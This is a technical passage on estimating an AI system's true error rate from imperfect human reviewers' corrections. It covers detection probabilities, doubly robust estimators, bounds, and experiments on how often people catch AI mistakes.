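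The estimated total amount of error is also biased if reviewers notice large errors more easily than small ones. Suppose 250 invoices are €10 too low and 250 are €190 too low, so the average error is still €100. Reviewers catch 30% of the small errors and 90% of the large ones, which makes 75 + 225 = 300 corrections. The estimated error rate is still correct at 5%, but the corrections add up to €43,500. Dividing that by the overall catch rate of 0.6 gives €72,500, or €7.25 per invoice instead of €5, because large errors are overrepresented among the corrections.

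Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers are as likely to notice small errors as large ones, but their own advice on numerical tasks suggests otherwise. They recommend planting errors that are large enough for a careful worker to reject but not so large that they are obvious. Their experiment with numerical answers, on the incomes of Californians, is a simulation, so it can't show how far real reviewers depart from the assumption.

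For yes-or-no outputs, the evaluator can solve this by treating the system's answer f as one of the features in X and using a separate q for each answer. Suppose reviewers find half of the 350 violations that the moderation system passed and five-sixths of the 150 innocent posts that it flagged. They make 175 + 125 = 300 corrections, so q is 0.6 overall, which gives the correct error rate. But the net change is 50, and 50/0.6 raises the count of rule-breaking posts only from 800 to 883, when the true number is 1,000. With a separate q for each answer, the estimated net change is 175/0.5 − 125/0.833 = 350 − 150 = 200, which raises the count to 1,000.

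### A baseline that the reviewer never saw

An organisation can easily lose the version of f that the reviewer saw. Suppose the log keeps only the final answers, and the evaluator tries to reconstruct f by running the current version of the AI on the same 10,000 items. The new version correctly answers 100 of the 500 items that the old version got wrong and makes no new errors, so its error rate is 4%.

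Of those 100 items, reviewers had corrected 60, and the other 40 still have the old mistake in the final answer. On the 60, the new output agrees with the final answer, so the evaluator no longer counts those corrections. On the 40, the new output is right and the final answer is wrong, so the evaluator counts the difference as a correction. With yes-or-no answers, the evaluator finds 300 − 60 + 40 = 280 differences and estimates an error rate of 280/(10,000 × 0.6), or about 4.7%. This matches neither the old version's true error rate of 5% nor the new version's 4%.

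### Easy errors and hard errors

Suppose that 300 of the 500 errors in the running example are easy to catch, such as misspelt names, and reviewers catch each with probability 0.9. The other 200 are hard, such as a plausible but wrong dosage, and reviewers catch each with probability 0.15. They correct 270 easy errors and 30 hard ones, 300 in all. Dividing 300 by the average detection probability, 0.6, gives the true number, 500, even though no single error has a detection probability of 0.6.

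This works because 0.6 is the average detection probability over the errors that occur: (300 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.15)/500. If a share ε₁ of outputs contain easy errors and ε₂ contain hard ones, the expected correction rate is ε₁q₁ + ε₂q₂. One constant q turns this into ε = ε₁ + ε₂ only if

q = (ε₁q₁ + ε₂q₂)/(ε₁ + ε₂).

Averaging q over a different mix of errors changes the estimate. For example, an evaluator who tests reviewers on fifty easy and fifty hard errors will measure a q of about 0.525 and report an error rate of 5.7%. Similarly, for AI judges, Choi and colleagues require that the wrong answers used to measure a judge's acceptance rate be representative of the wrong answers in the evaluation, and that the right answers used be representative of the right ones.

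Even the correct average catch rate gives wrong estimates for parts of the data. Suppose one department produces 6,000 of the outputs and all the easy errors, another produces 4,000 outputs and all the hard errors, and each has an error rate of 5%. Applying the average catch rate to each department would overestimate the first one's error rate and underestimate the second's.

| | Outputs | Errors | Corrections | Estimate with q = 0.6 | Estimate with the department's own q |
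|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department with easy errors | 6,000 | 300 | 270 | 7.5% | 5% |
| Department with hard errors | 4,000 | 200 | 30 | 1.25% | 5% |
| Both | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 5% | 5% |

If the same q is used for both departments, the first appears to have six times the error rate of the second. A manager relying on this estimate would put more effort into fixing the outputs whose errors reviewers already catch than into those whose errors get through.

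Comparisons over time fail for the same reason. Suppose an update removes half of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, so the true error rate falls from 5% to 3.5%. Reviewers now correct 135 + 30 = 165 errors, and the old q of 0.6 gives an estimate of 2.75%. The estimate has fallen by 45% but the true error rate by only 30%, because the remaining errors are harder to catch and the true average q is now 0.47. An evaluator who measured q on an earlier model will overstate progress whenever developers remove the easy errors first.

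Adding a second reviewer does not remove the problem, and it can bias an estimate that was correct. If each error had a detection probability of 0.6, two reviewers working independently would catch 1 − 0.4² = 84% of them. With 300 easy and 200 hard errors, two reviewers catch about 297 of the easy ones and 56 of the hard ones, or 353 in all. Dividing by 0.84 gives about 420 errors, or 4.2%, when there are actually 500. Chew and Williams found a similar failure in simulations where some items were difficult for everyone. Their estimates of a regression coefficient whose true value was 1 were too low by between 0.41 and 0.85 when they treated ordinary labels as correct, including the majority vote of two coders, because the coders tended to make the same mistakes.

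Researchers on positive-unlabelled learning call a labelling process "selected at random" if the chance that a positive case gets a label depends only on its recorded attributes. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* gives the example of patients, whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on the severity of their symptoms and their socioeconomic status. Here, that chance is the detection probability q(X). *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) gives each labelled case a weight based on its labelling probability. In the example of hard and easy errors, a corrected hard error with q = 0.15 stands for about 6.7 errors, 5.7 of which reviewers missed, while a corrected easy one stands for only 1.1.

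The data alone cannot determine q(X), or even a constant q. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) proposes dividing the data into groups in which the labelling probability is constant, and assuming that each group contains some cases that are certainly positive. In a review process, outputs the evaluator already knows are wrong can serve as these cases.

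### Detection that varies with the sampling weights

Evaluators often review risky outputs more heavily, and errors in risky outputs may also be harder to catch. If they are, the average q depends on how the evaluator weights the errors. Suppose the 200 hard errors are in a risky group and the 300 easy errors are in the rest. The evaluator reviews half of the risky group and one in eight of the other outputs. The reviewed outputs contain about 100 hard errors and 37.5 easy ones. Reviewers catch 15 of the hard errors and about 34 of the easy ones.

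If an expert rechecks the reviewed outputs and finds that reviewers caught about 49 of about 138 errors, q seems to be about 0.35. But most errors in this sample are hard ones, which make up only 40% of errors overall. Applying the sampling weights to the corrections gives 15/0.5 + 33.75/0.125 = 300, the number reviewers would have made if they had seen every output. Dividing 300 by 0.35 gives about 850 errors, an error rate of about 8.5%. Applying the same weights to the expert's findings gives 100/0.5 + 37.5/0.125 = 500 errors, so q is 300/500 = 0.6.

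Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views on Pinterest that go to posts violating a policy. Each day they draw a random sample in which popular and risky-looking posts have a higher chance of selection, and they weight the labels accordingly. If the labelling model makes more mistakes on popular posts, a validation set assembled for convenience will give different error rates from the view-weighted averages that affect the result. The team therefore sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and applies the same weights to their findings.

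The estimate can be far off when the error rate is weighted by views. Suppose the 200 hard errors are in 1,000 popular outputs with ten views each, and the 300 easy ones are in the other 9,000 outputs, with one view each. Out of 19,000 views, 2,300 go to wrong outputs, or 12.1%. Reviewers correct 30 hard errors and 270 easy ones, which account for 30 × 10 + 270 = 570 views. Dividing by 0.6, the average q across errors, gives 950 views, or 5%. This is less than half the true rate because the average q weighted by views is only 0.25.

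### Errors that nobody can catch

For some errors, such as a precedent missing from a legal draft, q can be zero. Suppose 100 of the 500 errors in the running example are like this, and reviewers catch each of the other 400 with probability 0.75. They make 300 corrections, as before. An evaluator who tests reviewers with errors that people can catch will measure a q of 0.75 and estimate 300/0.75 = 400 errors, or 4%.

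This 4% is the correct rate of detectable errors, but nothing in the data shows that the other 100 errors exist. Weighting cannot account for them, because it multiplies corrections and these errors produce none. A larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 4%. Dividing the number of corrections by 0.6, the average catch rate over all 500 errors, would give the right total, but the evaluator cannot calculate that average without already knowing how many errors are undetectable.

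Errors that reviewers rarely catch are a problem in practice, even though the proof covers them. If reviewers catch each of 100 errors with probability 0.01, they will catch one on average, and each error they catch will count as 100. The estimate is unbiased, but it will be zero in the 37% of batches where reviewers catch none.

Whether an error is detectable depends on the reviewer and what they have to work with. An expert who repeats the legal research can find the missing precedent, so an expert audit would include it in both q and ε. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one their expert procedure would assign, and they show that any bias in the experts' labels carries over to the estimate. The estimate leaves out any error that the experts also miss. An evaluator should therefore report the result as the rate of errors that a particular kind of check can find.

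### From bounds on q to bounds on the error rate

An evaluator who doesn't know q exactly may still be able to say that it lies in a certain range. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, worked out what follows from such a range for COVID-19 tests, which miss some infections just as reviewers miss some errors. If everyone takes the test and there are no false positives, the share infected lies between the share testing positive divided by the highest plausible detection rate and the same share divided by the lowest. For reviews, with c as the correction rate,

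c/q_high ≤ ε ≤ c/q_low.

With c = 3% and q between 0.5 and 0.75, the error rate lies between 4% and 6%. The corrections alone give a lower bound of 3%, which corresponds to q_high = 1. The upper bound depends only on q_low, so if the evaluator can rule out only values of q below 0.1, the error rate could be as high as 30%.

Stoye notes that the detection rate can vary as long as it stays within the range used for the bounds. For the overall error rate, only the average detection rate over the errors that occur needs to be in that range. In the example with easy and hard errors, a range of 0.5 to 0.75 is valid because it contains the average, 0.6, even though the rates for easy errors (0.9) and hard errors (0.15) both fall outside it. Bounding each department's error rate would require a range that contains that department's own average.

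The same calculation can account for undetectable errors. Suppose an evaluator trusts the figure of 0.75 for detectable errors and judges that at most a fifth of all errors are undetectable. The average q is then at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the error rate is between 4% and 5%. The evaluator has to base the judgment about the undetectable share on evidence from outside the correction record, such as a study in which experts redid some of the work from scratch.

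False corrections widen the range. If reviewers change between 0% and 1% of correct outputs and the observed correction rate is 3.95%, the lowest possible error rate is (3.95% − 1%)/(0.75 − 0.01), or 4.0%, and the highest is 3.95%/0.5, or 7.9%. These ranges come from not knowing how reviewers behave, so more outputs will not narrow them. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

Assuming a range for the share of approved outputs that are wrong, instead of a range for q, partly fixes the answer in advance. Stoye criticises the equivalent choice in earlier work on COVID-19, which assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were accurate. Under that assumption, the upper bound on the infection rate could not fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes that between 1% and 5% of approved outputs are wrong will never report an error rate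 below 1%, however good the AI system is.

Stoye's bounds also apply when only some people are tested and they aren't chosen at random. Suppose reviewers pick 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs themselves and correct 60. With q between 0.5 and 0.75, those 2,000 outputs contain between 80 and 120 errors. The other 8,000 could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate lies anywhere from 0.8% to 81.2%. If the evaluator can assume that wrong outputs were at least as likely as right ones to be picked, the unreviewed outputs have an error rate no higher than the reviewed ones, and the upper bound drops to 6%. For COVID-19 tests in early 2020, Stoye assumed that infected people were at least as likely as uninfected people to be tested, and that the detection rate was between 0.7 and 0.95. These assumptions were enough to show by mid-April that COVID-19 killed a much larger share of infected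 people in Italy than influenza does. If the 2,000 AI outputs were instead chosen at random, the same 60 corrections would put the error rate between 4% and 6%, before allowing for sampling error.

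## What does double robustness protect against, and what does it not?

The estimator of Yin and colleagues is doubly robust, meaning that the estimate is correct if either the sampling probabilities or the prediction model is right, even if the other is wrong. When reviewers are imperfect, the estimate also depends on the detection probability q, which double robustness does not cover. If q is wrong, the estimated error rate will be wrong, however well the model predicts where the errors are.

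### The classic estimator

*Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994) introduced the family for data with missing values. According to Bang and Robins (2005), Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins showed in 1999 that the family is doubly robust.

Suppose that experts who never make mistakes check some of the outputs, so every verdict is the true Z. The evaluator also has a prediction model g, which forecasts from an item's features X the chance that the output is wrong. The estimated error rate is the average, over all outputs, of

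g + (ξ/π)(Z − g).

This is the augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) formula described earlier, with the forecast g in place of f and the verdict Z in place of Y.

Let r(X) be the true chance that an output with features X is wrong, and let π̃ be the sampling probability that the evaluator uses, which may differ from the real one. Among outputs with features X, ξ averages π and Z averages r, so the average contribution is g + (π/π̃)(r − g). Subtracting r gives the bias:

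(1 − π/π̃)(g − r).

The bias is one error multiplied by another, so it is zero if either π̃ = π or g = r.

In the earlier example of uneven sampling, r is 15% for the 2,000 difficult outputs and 2.5% for the other 8,000. The evaluator reviews 1,000 from each group, and the experts find 150 errors among the difficult ones and 25 among the rest. The real sampling probabilities are 0.5 and 0.125, but an evaluator who has lost track of them might use 0.2 for every output.

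| Sampling probabilities | Forecast for difficult outputs | Forecast for other outputs | Errors according to the forecasts alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrong | 15% | 2.5% | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong | none | none | – | 875 |
| Wrong | 10% | 3.75% | 500 | 688 |
| Wrong | 2.5% | 5% | 450 | 950 |

The estimate stays unbiased when the sampling probabilities are right, even if the forecast is twice the true number of errors. It also stays unbiased when the probabilities are wrong but the forecasts are right. In that case, the forecasts for the 2,000 reviewed outputs add up to 150 + 25 = 175, exactly the number of errors the experts found, so there is no gap for the wrong weights to inflate.

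The bias is also small when the sampling probability and the model are both slightly wrong, because it depends on the product of their errors. If the real sampling probability is 10% higher than the evaluator thinks, and the model forecasts 5.5% when the truth is 5%, the bias is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05 percentage points. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, explains that this is why analysts can use flexible machine-learning models in these estimators. Such models approach the truth slowly, but the product of two small errors shrinks faster than either one.

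Both ingredients depend on the recorded features X, and neither helps if selection also depends on anything else. In *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) list measuring every relevant characteristic as a separate requirement in studies of treatment effects. In the earlier example, the review queue puts outputs with user complaints first. An evaluator who did not record the complaints can at best forecast 5% for every output, and still estimates 800 errors instead of 500.

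### Imperfect reviewers add a second source of bias

When ordinary reviewers replace the experts, the evaluator sees the correction D instead of Z and divides it by the detection probability. The general form for partial review is the average of

g + (ξ/π)(D/q − g).

Setting g to zero gives the error-rate formula used so far. If the evaluator plants errors, ξζ replaces ξ and (1 − ρ)π replaces π.

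Let q̃ be the detection probability that the evaluator assumes, and suppose that reviewers leave right outputs alone. The bias follows in three steps.

1. Among reviewed outputs with features X, D averages qr, so D/q̃ − g averages qr/q̃ − g.
2. The average contribution of an output is therefore g + (π/π̃)(qr/q̃ − g).
3. Subtracting r, and splitting qr/q̃ − g into (r − g) + r(q/q̃ − 1), gives the bias as the average over all items of

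(1 − π/π̃)(g − r) + (π/π̃) · r · (q/q̃ − 1).

The first term is the classic product, which vanishes if either π̃ or g is right. The second term does not contain g, and it vanishes only if q̃ is right, either for each kind of item or on average over the errors that occur.

Suppose q is 0.6 and the evaluator believes it is 0.8. With the right sampling probabilities, the bias is r × (0.75 − 1), or minus a quarter of the error rate, so the estimate is again 3.75% instead of 5%, even if the forecast is perfect. If reviewers check a random 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs, they make 60 corrections, which the evaluator counts as 60/0.8 = 75 errors. The model correctly forecasts 100 errors in that sample. The evaluator multiplies the difference of −25 by five to scale it to all 10,000 outputs, which lowers the estimate from the correct 500 errors to 375. Reporting the forecast alone would have been more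 accurate.

When reviewers check every output, ξ/π is 1 and the forecast cancels out of the formula, leaving D/q̃. Even an excellent prediction model therefore doesn't change the estimate.

Double robustness does not protect against errors in q, because the classic estimator needs to know which items have a true verdict, and the correction record does not show this for outputs that the reviewer left unchanged.

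Search engines have a closely related problem. A user clicks on a document only after looking at it, and nobody records whether the user looked at the documents that went unclicked. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, models the chance of a click as α times the document's relevance plus β, where both α and β depend on the document's position on the page. Here α corresponds to the detection probability, and β, which covers clicks that a document attracts regardless of relevance, resembles the rate of false corrections. The estimator is unbiased if α and β are right and, for each document, either the display probabilities or the forecast of its relevance is right. Double robustness therefore protects against an error in one of those last two, but not against errors in the model of user behaviour. Oosterhuis writes that the need for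 accurate α and β "seems inescapable", partly because user behaviour also enters the quantity that the estimator targets. An AI system's error rate does not depend on its reviewers in that way, but the bias formula for estimating it has the same structure.

A doubly robust method can also be unbiased for a quantity other than the true error rate. In *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, Liu and Wang (2019) reduce the number of paid annotators by training a model to imitate each one, then correcting the imitations with a sample of real answers. They prove that the result is unbiased for the average score they would get if every annotator labelled every item. This removes the bias from asking only some annotators, but if all of them would miss the same error, the estimate will not include it.

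### Why the average answer has more protection

The formula of Yin and colleagues for the average true answer behaves differently. It starts from the system's own output f and adds (Y − f)ξ/(π̃q̃). Reviewers make, on average, a fraction q of the changes they should make, so the bias is the average over all items of

[πq/(π̃q̃) − 1](Y* − f).

The bias is a single product that includes q̃. It vanishes if the evaluator has the right value for πq, or if f is right on average among items with the same features. An accurate enough AI system therefore protects the estimate of the average answer against a wrong q.

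For example, suppose 4,300 of 10,000 posts break the rules. The moderation system misses 400 of them and wrongly marks 100 other posts, so it marks 4,000 in total and makes 500 errors. Reviewers see every post and catch 60% of each kind of error, so they mark 240 more posts and clear 60.

| | Starting point | True value | Estimate with q̃ = 0.6 | Estimate with q̃ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 + 0.018/0.6 = 0.43 | 0.40 + 0.018/0.8 = 0.4225 |
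| Error rate | 0% | 5% | 3%/0.6 = 5% | 3%/0.8 = 3.75% |

With the wrong q̃, both estimates move three-quarters of the way from their starting points to the truth. The estimate of the average answer starts from the system's outputs, which are already close, so it ends up less than one percentage point off. The error-rate estimate starts from the guess that every output is right, which is correct on average only for a system that makes no mistakes, so it has no comparable protection.

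Even for the average answer, the protection depends on how the errors cancel. In the earlier example of a system that passes 250 violations and marks 250 innocent posts, any single value of q̃ gives the correct average. But suppose the evaluator uses a separate detection probability for each kind of error and overstates only the one for passed violations, using 0.8 instead of 0.6. The estimated net change is then 150/0.8 − 150/0.6, or about −62 posts, although the true net change is zero.

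### A forecast trained on corrections

A model can learn r(X) only from outputs that someone has verified as correct or incorrect. The correction record instead contains D, which records whether a reviewer corrected each output. A model trained on this record therefore learns the chance that a reviewer corrects an output, which is q(X) · r(X). *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves the equivalent result for positive-unlabelled learning.

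In the earlier example, two departments both had an error rate of 5%, but reviewers caught 90% of the errors in one and 15% in the other. A model trained on the corrections would forecast 4.5% for the first department and 0.75% for the second, so it understates the true rate most where reviewers miss the most errors. An evaluator who knew each department's catch rate q could divide the forecast by q and recover 5% in both cases (4.5%/0.9 and 0.75%/0.15). But the adjusted forecast would then depend on q as much as the weighted corrections do.

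Elkan and Noto's well-known 2008 method is meant to estimate q, the labelling probability, from the same data. As *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) explains, it trains a model to predict which cases have labels, then estimates q from the model's scores on the labelled cases. When a case is certainly positive, r is 1 and the score equals q, so the method requires features that identify some errors with near certainty. If every output in the running example looks alike and has a 5% chance of being wrong, the model will predict a 3% chance of correction for each one. The evaluator would then conclude that q is 0.03 instead of 0.6, and that the error rate is 3%/0.03, or 100%. The method also assumes that q is constant, and *PUATE* (2025) notes that the method may be invalid when q varies.

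A forecast built from corrections can make a wrong q look well supported. Suppose the evaluator divides the 3% forecast by the mistaken q̃ of 0.8 and gets 3.75% for every output. The weighted corrections also give 3.75%, because they use the same mistaken q̃. A forecast trained on expert verdicts would give 5%, and the evaluator could tell from the discrepancy that something was wrong, but not whether the fault was in the forecast or the weighted corrections.

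### When both ingredients are wrong

Double robustness gives no guarantee when the sampling probabilities and the forecasts are both wrong, and combining them can be worse than using either alone. In the example with difficult outputs, a model that gets the two groups the wrong way round forecasts 450 errors in total, close to the true 500. Using only the wrong sampling probabilities gives an estimate of 875. Combining the two gives 950, because the wrong weights multiply the gap between the experts' findings and the bad forecasts.

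Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026), in *Rescuing double robustness*, call this "double fragility". They reran a well-known simulation from Kang and Schafer's *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008), in which the analyst estimates an average from data with missing values. The true average is 210. Four hidden variables determine both the values and the chance of observing them, but the analyst sees only distorted versions of these variables, so the usual models of both are wrong. The table gives the root-mean-square error over 1,000 repetitions, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight.

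| Method, with both models wrong | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts alone | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Weighting alone | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| Doubly robust | 21.9 | 77.6 |
| Doubly robust with clipping | 3.8 | 2.2 |

More data made the doubly robust estimate worse. Its median error was much smaller, at 4.0 with 200 cases and 5.3 with 1,000, so most of the error came from a minority of samples where the estimate was far off. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2008), in *Comment*, had traced the poor results in Kang and Schafer's example to highly variable weights. If a model wrongly gives a few observed cases a tiny chance of being observed, those cases can dominate the estimate. Robins and colleagues suggest that using the forecasts alone may then be preferable.

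Clipping, which Testa and colleagues first proposed in 2025, limits the error of a doubly robust estimate. That estimate equals the forecast-only estimate plus the weighting-only estimate, minus a term made of weighted forecasts. In the example above, this is 450 + 875 − 375 = 950. Clipping forces the subtracted term to lie between the two simple estimates, plus or minus a chosen slack. With no slack, 375 becomes 450 and the result drops to 875. The error then never exceeds that of the worse simple estimate, though in this example the two errors are equal. When at least one ingredient is right, clipping becomes unnecessary as the data grow, and the estimate still approaches the truth.

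The recommended default slack is too large for rare errors. It is a scale factor multiplied by log(n)/n^¼. With 10,000 outputs, an error rate of 5%, and the standard deviation of Z (about 0.22) as the scale factor, the slack is about 20 percentage points in each direction. An evaluator would have to choose a much smaller value, or zero, for clipping to have any effect.

An evaluator can avoid double fragility by drawing the review sample at random and recording each output's selection probability, because π is then correct by design. The prediction model is still useful, but only for narrowing the confidence interval. Double fragility is mainly a risk with old review queues, where the evaluator must estimate the chance that each output reached a reviewer.

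Clipping does not help when the detection probability is wrong. With a perfect forecast of 5% and q̃ = 0.8, the weighted corrections and the doubly robust estimate both give 3.75%. This value is already within the range of the two simple estimates, so clipping leaves it unchanged.

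## How often do people catch AI mistakes?

In experiments where the researchers knew which AI outputs were wrong, people caught between about 20% and 80% of the mistakes, depending mainly on the kind of error and the reviewer. An evaluator therefore can't take a catch rate q from one setting and use it in another. People also changed about 10% or more of the correct outputs, and when the true error rate is low, these false corrections can make up most of the estimate. None of the experiments tested what happens when errors are rare.

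### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes language models had made in earlier work. They scored each worker on the last seven tables, where four of the values were wrong.

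About 67% of the workers' verdicts were right. That figure reflects both missed errors and false corrections, but the results for each kind of error make it possible to separate the two. Workers caught 82% of the errors with mixed-up digits and about 77% of those with values from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. If the four scored errors were one of each kind (digits, year, category and definition), q was about 0.67 on average.

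The overall accuracy then implies that workers rejected about a third of the correct values. Most of these false corrections came from the table for BlackBerry, where 79% of workers rejected a correct value. To recognise it as correct, workers had to know two different ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. For the other two correct values, the implied rate of false corrections is roughly 10%.

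### Why a catch rate needs a false-correction rate beside it

On a two-choice question, someone who flips a coin catches half of an AI system's errors but also changes half of its right answers. A catch rate therefore shows skill only if it is higher than the rate of false corrections.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had answered exactly one of each person's four wrong when tested beforehand. People first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned the model in a chat, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave a final answer.

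They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they answered incorrectly on about 18% of the questions the model got right. They departed from wrong answers about twice as often as from right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but flipping a coin to decide whether each answer was wrong would have caught more errors, about half on average.

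Even 37.5% overstates how often people recognized a wrong answer. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In another 12, the person had apparently clicked the wrong option, used an outside source, known the answer already or learned nothing useful from the chat. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, in which people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer from its replies.

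Professionals also miss many errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5. They altered some of its scores by at least two points, then showed the scores to 12 people with teaching experience who had already scored the same videos unaided. These reviewers disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group gave the right rating only 20% of the time.

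| Study | Reviewers and task | Source of the errors | Share of outputs wrong | Errors caught | Right outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers checking emissions figures | Researchers wrote them | 57% | About 67% | About 33% (10% without the BlackBerry table) |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 people answering hard questions with a chatbot | The model's own mistakes | 25% | 37.5% | About 18% |
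| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience checking scores for videos | Researchers altered AI scores | About 25% | 44% | 10% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists rating mammograms | Researchers simulated the AI | 30% | 20–46% | 18–20% |

These studies define a catch in different ways. Beck and colleagues count a catch when a worker marks a wrong value as incorrect, and Dong and colleagues count one when a reviewer disagrees with a score. In the radiology study, a radiologist had to give the right rating, so replacing a wrong suggestion with another wrong category counts as a miss. An evaluator who uses one of these figures for q would have to define a correction D in the same way.

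Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can make people perform worse than they would have alone. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, wrong AI advice in an experiment with 223 health professionals lowered their diagnostic accuracy well below what they achieved without it.

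### Which errors people miss

The emissions experiment shows how far q can vary within one task. The same workers, using the same screen, caught 82% of the digit errors and 31% of the definition errors. A worker can find a digit error by comparing two numbers, but to find a definition error, they have to understand the rules well enough to see that a number from the table is the wrong one to use.

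If an evaluator measured q with digit errors but the AI system made only definition errors, the evaluator would estimate a true error rate of 5% as 1.9%.

Larger errors are easier to catch. In the *EduPanel* experiment, reviewers caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. The estimate of the average answer is based on the assumption that reviewers notice small errors as readily as large ones, which these results contradict.

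How often reviewers correct an error may also depend on its direction, but the pattern differs between studies. Dong and colleagues found that reviewers caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one suggested grade of 5 out of 10, for work that deserved either an 8 or a 2. When the grade came with an AI label, teachers on average closed 47% of the three-point gap if it was too harsh and 40% if it was too generous. Both results are a reason to use a separate q for each direction of error.

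The teachers had an easy task, because a list beside the student's work marked each of the five answers right or wrong, and they could work out the fair grade by counting. They still left more than half of the error in place, on average. Goulas and colleagues did not report how many teachers changed the grade. The experiment also can't measure false corrections, because every grade was wrong.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This fall of about 88% is one of the best results for human review. But the review also warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. An evaluator who applied a catch rate (q) of 0.88 to a system whose errors are mostly omissions, like the missing precedent in a legal draft, would probably underestimate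 its errors.

Sometimes every reviewer on a panel misses the same error. One of the videos in the *EduPanel* study wrongly said that cells copy their DNA in the first phase of meiosis, when they do so before meiosis begins. All 12 reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video unaided, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. The error was in a video rather than an AI output, but reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge would miss it in either. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that required outside knowledge from their test, so their 44% is probably higher than the catch rate for all the errors such a system could make.

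Other errors show up only across many decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates to interview with help from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of some races over others. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that the four candidates being compared for each job were equally qualified, so no single recommendation would have looked like a mistake. With neutral recommendations or none, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the bias was severe, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. A record of their corrections would therefore show almost no sign of the bias.

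### Differences between reviewers

Experience made a large difference among the radiologists. When the AI suggestion was wrong, the least experienced gave the right rating for 19.8% of mammograms, the moderately experienced for 24.8% and the most experienced for 45.5%. In the running example, replacing reviewers like the least experienced radiologists with reviewers like the most experienced would raise the correction rate from 1% to 2.3%, even though the AI system would be no worse.

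When the suggestion was right, all three groups gave the right rating about 80% of the time, so experience made little difference to the rate of false correction.

Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance among the online workers, a result that the journal version by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) also emphasises. The researchers had surveyed some of the workers about AI and automation a week before the task. Sceptical workers caught more errors than those with a favourable view of AI and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. More than half of the workers had not taken the survey, and they missed about as many errors as those with a favourable view. An organisation that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes may therefore get a lower catch rate than it would from a sceptical group.

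The teachers' experiment tested trust in AI more directly, by changing only the label on the grade. When the grade was too harsh, the average gap remaining after review was 1.58 points if teachers thought the grade came from an AI and 1.38 if they thought it came from a colleague. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing these groups, because some of their uncertainty ranges overlap. But the finding about confidence with technology fits the survey of online workers, and both suggest that early adopters of AI may be poor at catching its mistakes.

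General ability seems to be a weaker predictor of accuracy. In the chatbot experiment, people with better numeracy scores were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect relationship), but scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did not predict accuracy. An evaluator therefore can't use an aptitude test instead of measuring q.

### How the review screen changes the result

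Beck and colleagues required half of the workers to type the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers made fewer corrections and missed more errors than those who only had to click. But they made fewer false corrections, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

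The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject anything, right or wrong. An organisation that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy would conclude that the new form was harmless or even helpful, but its error-rate estimate would be wrong if it kept using the old q. Any change to the review screen is therefore a reason to measure q and the false-correction rate again.

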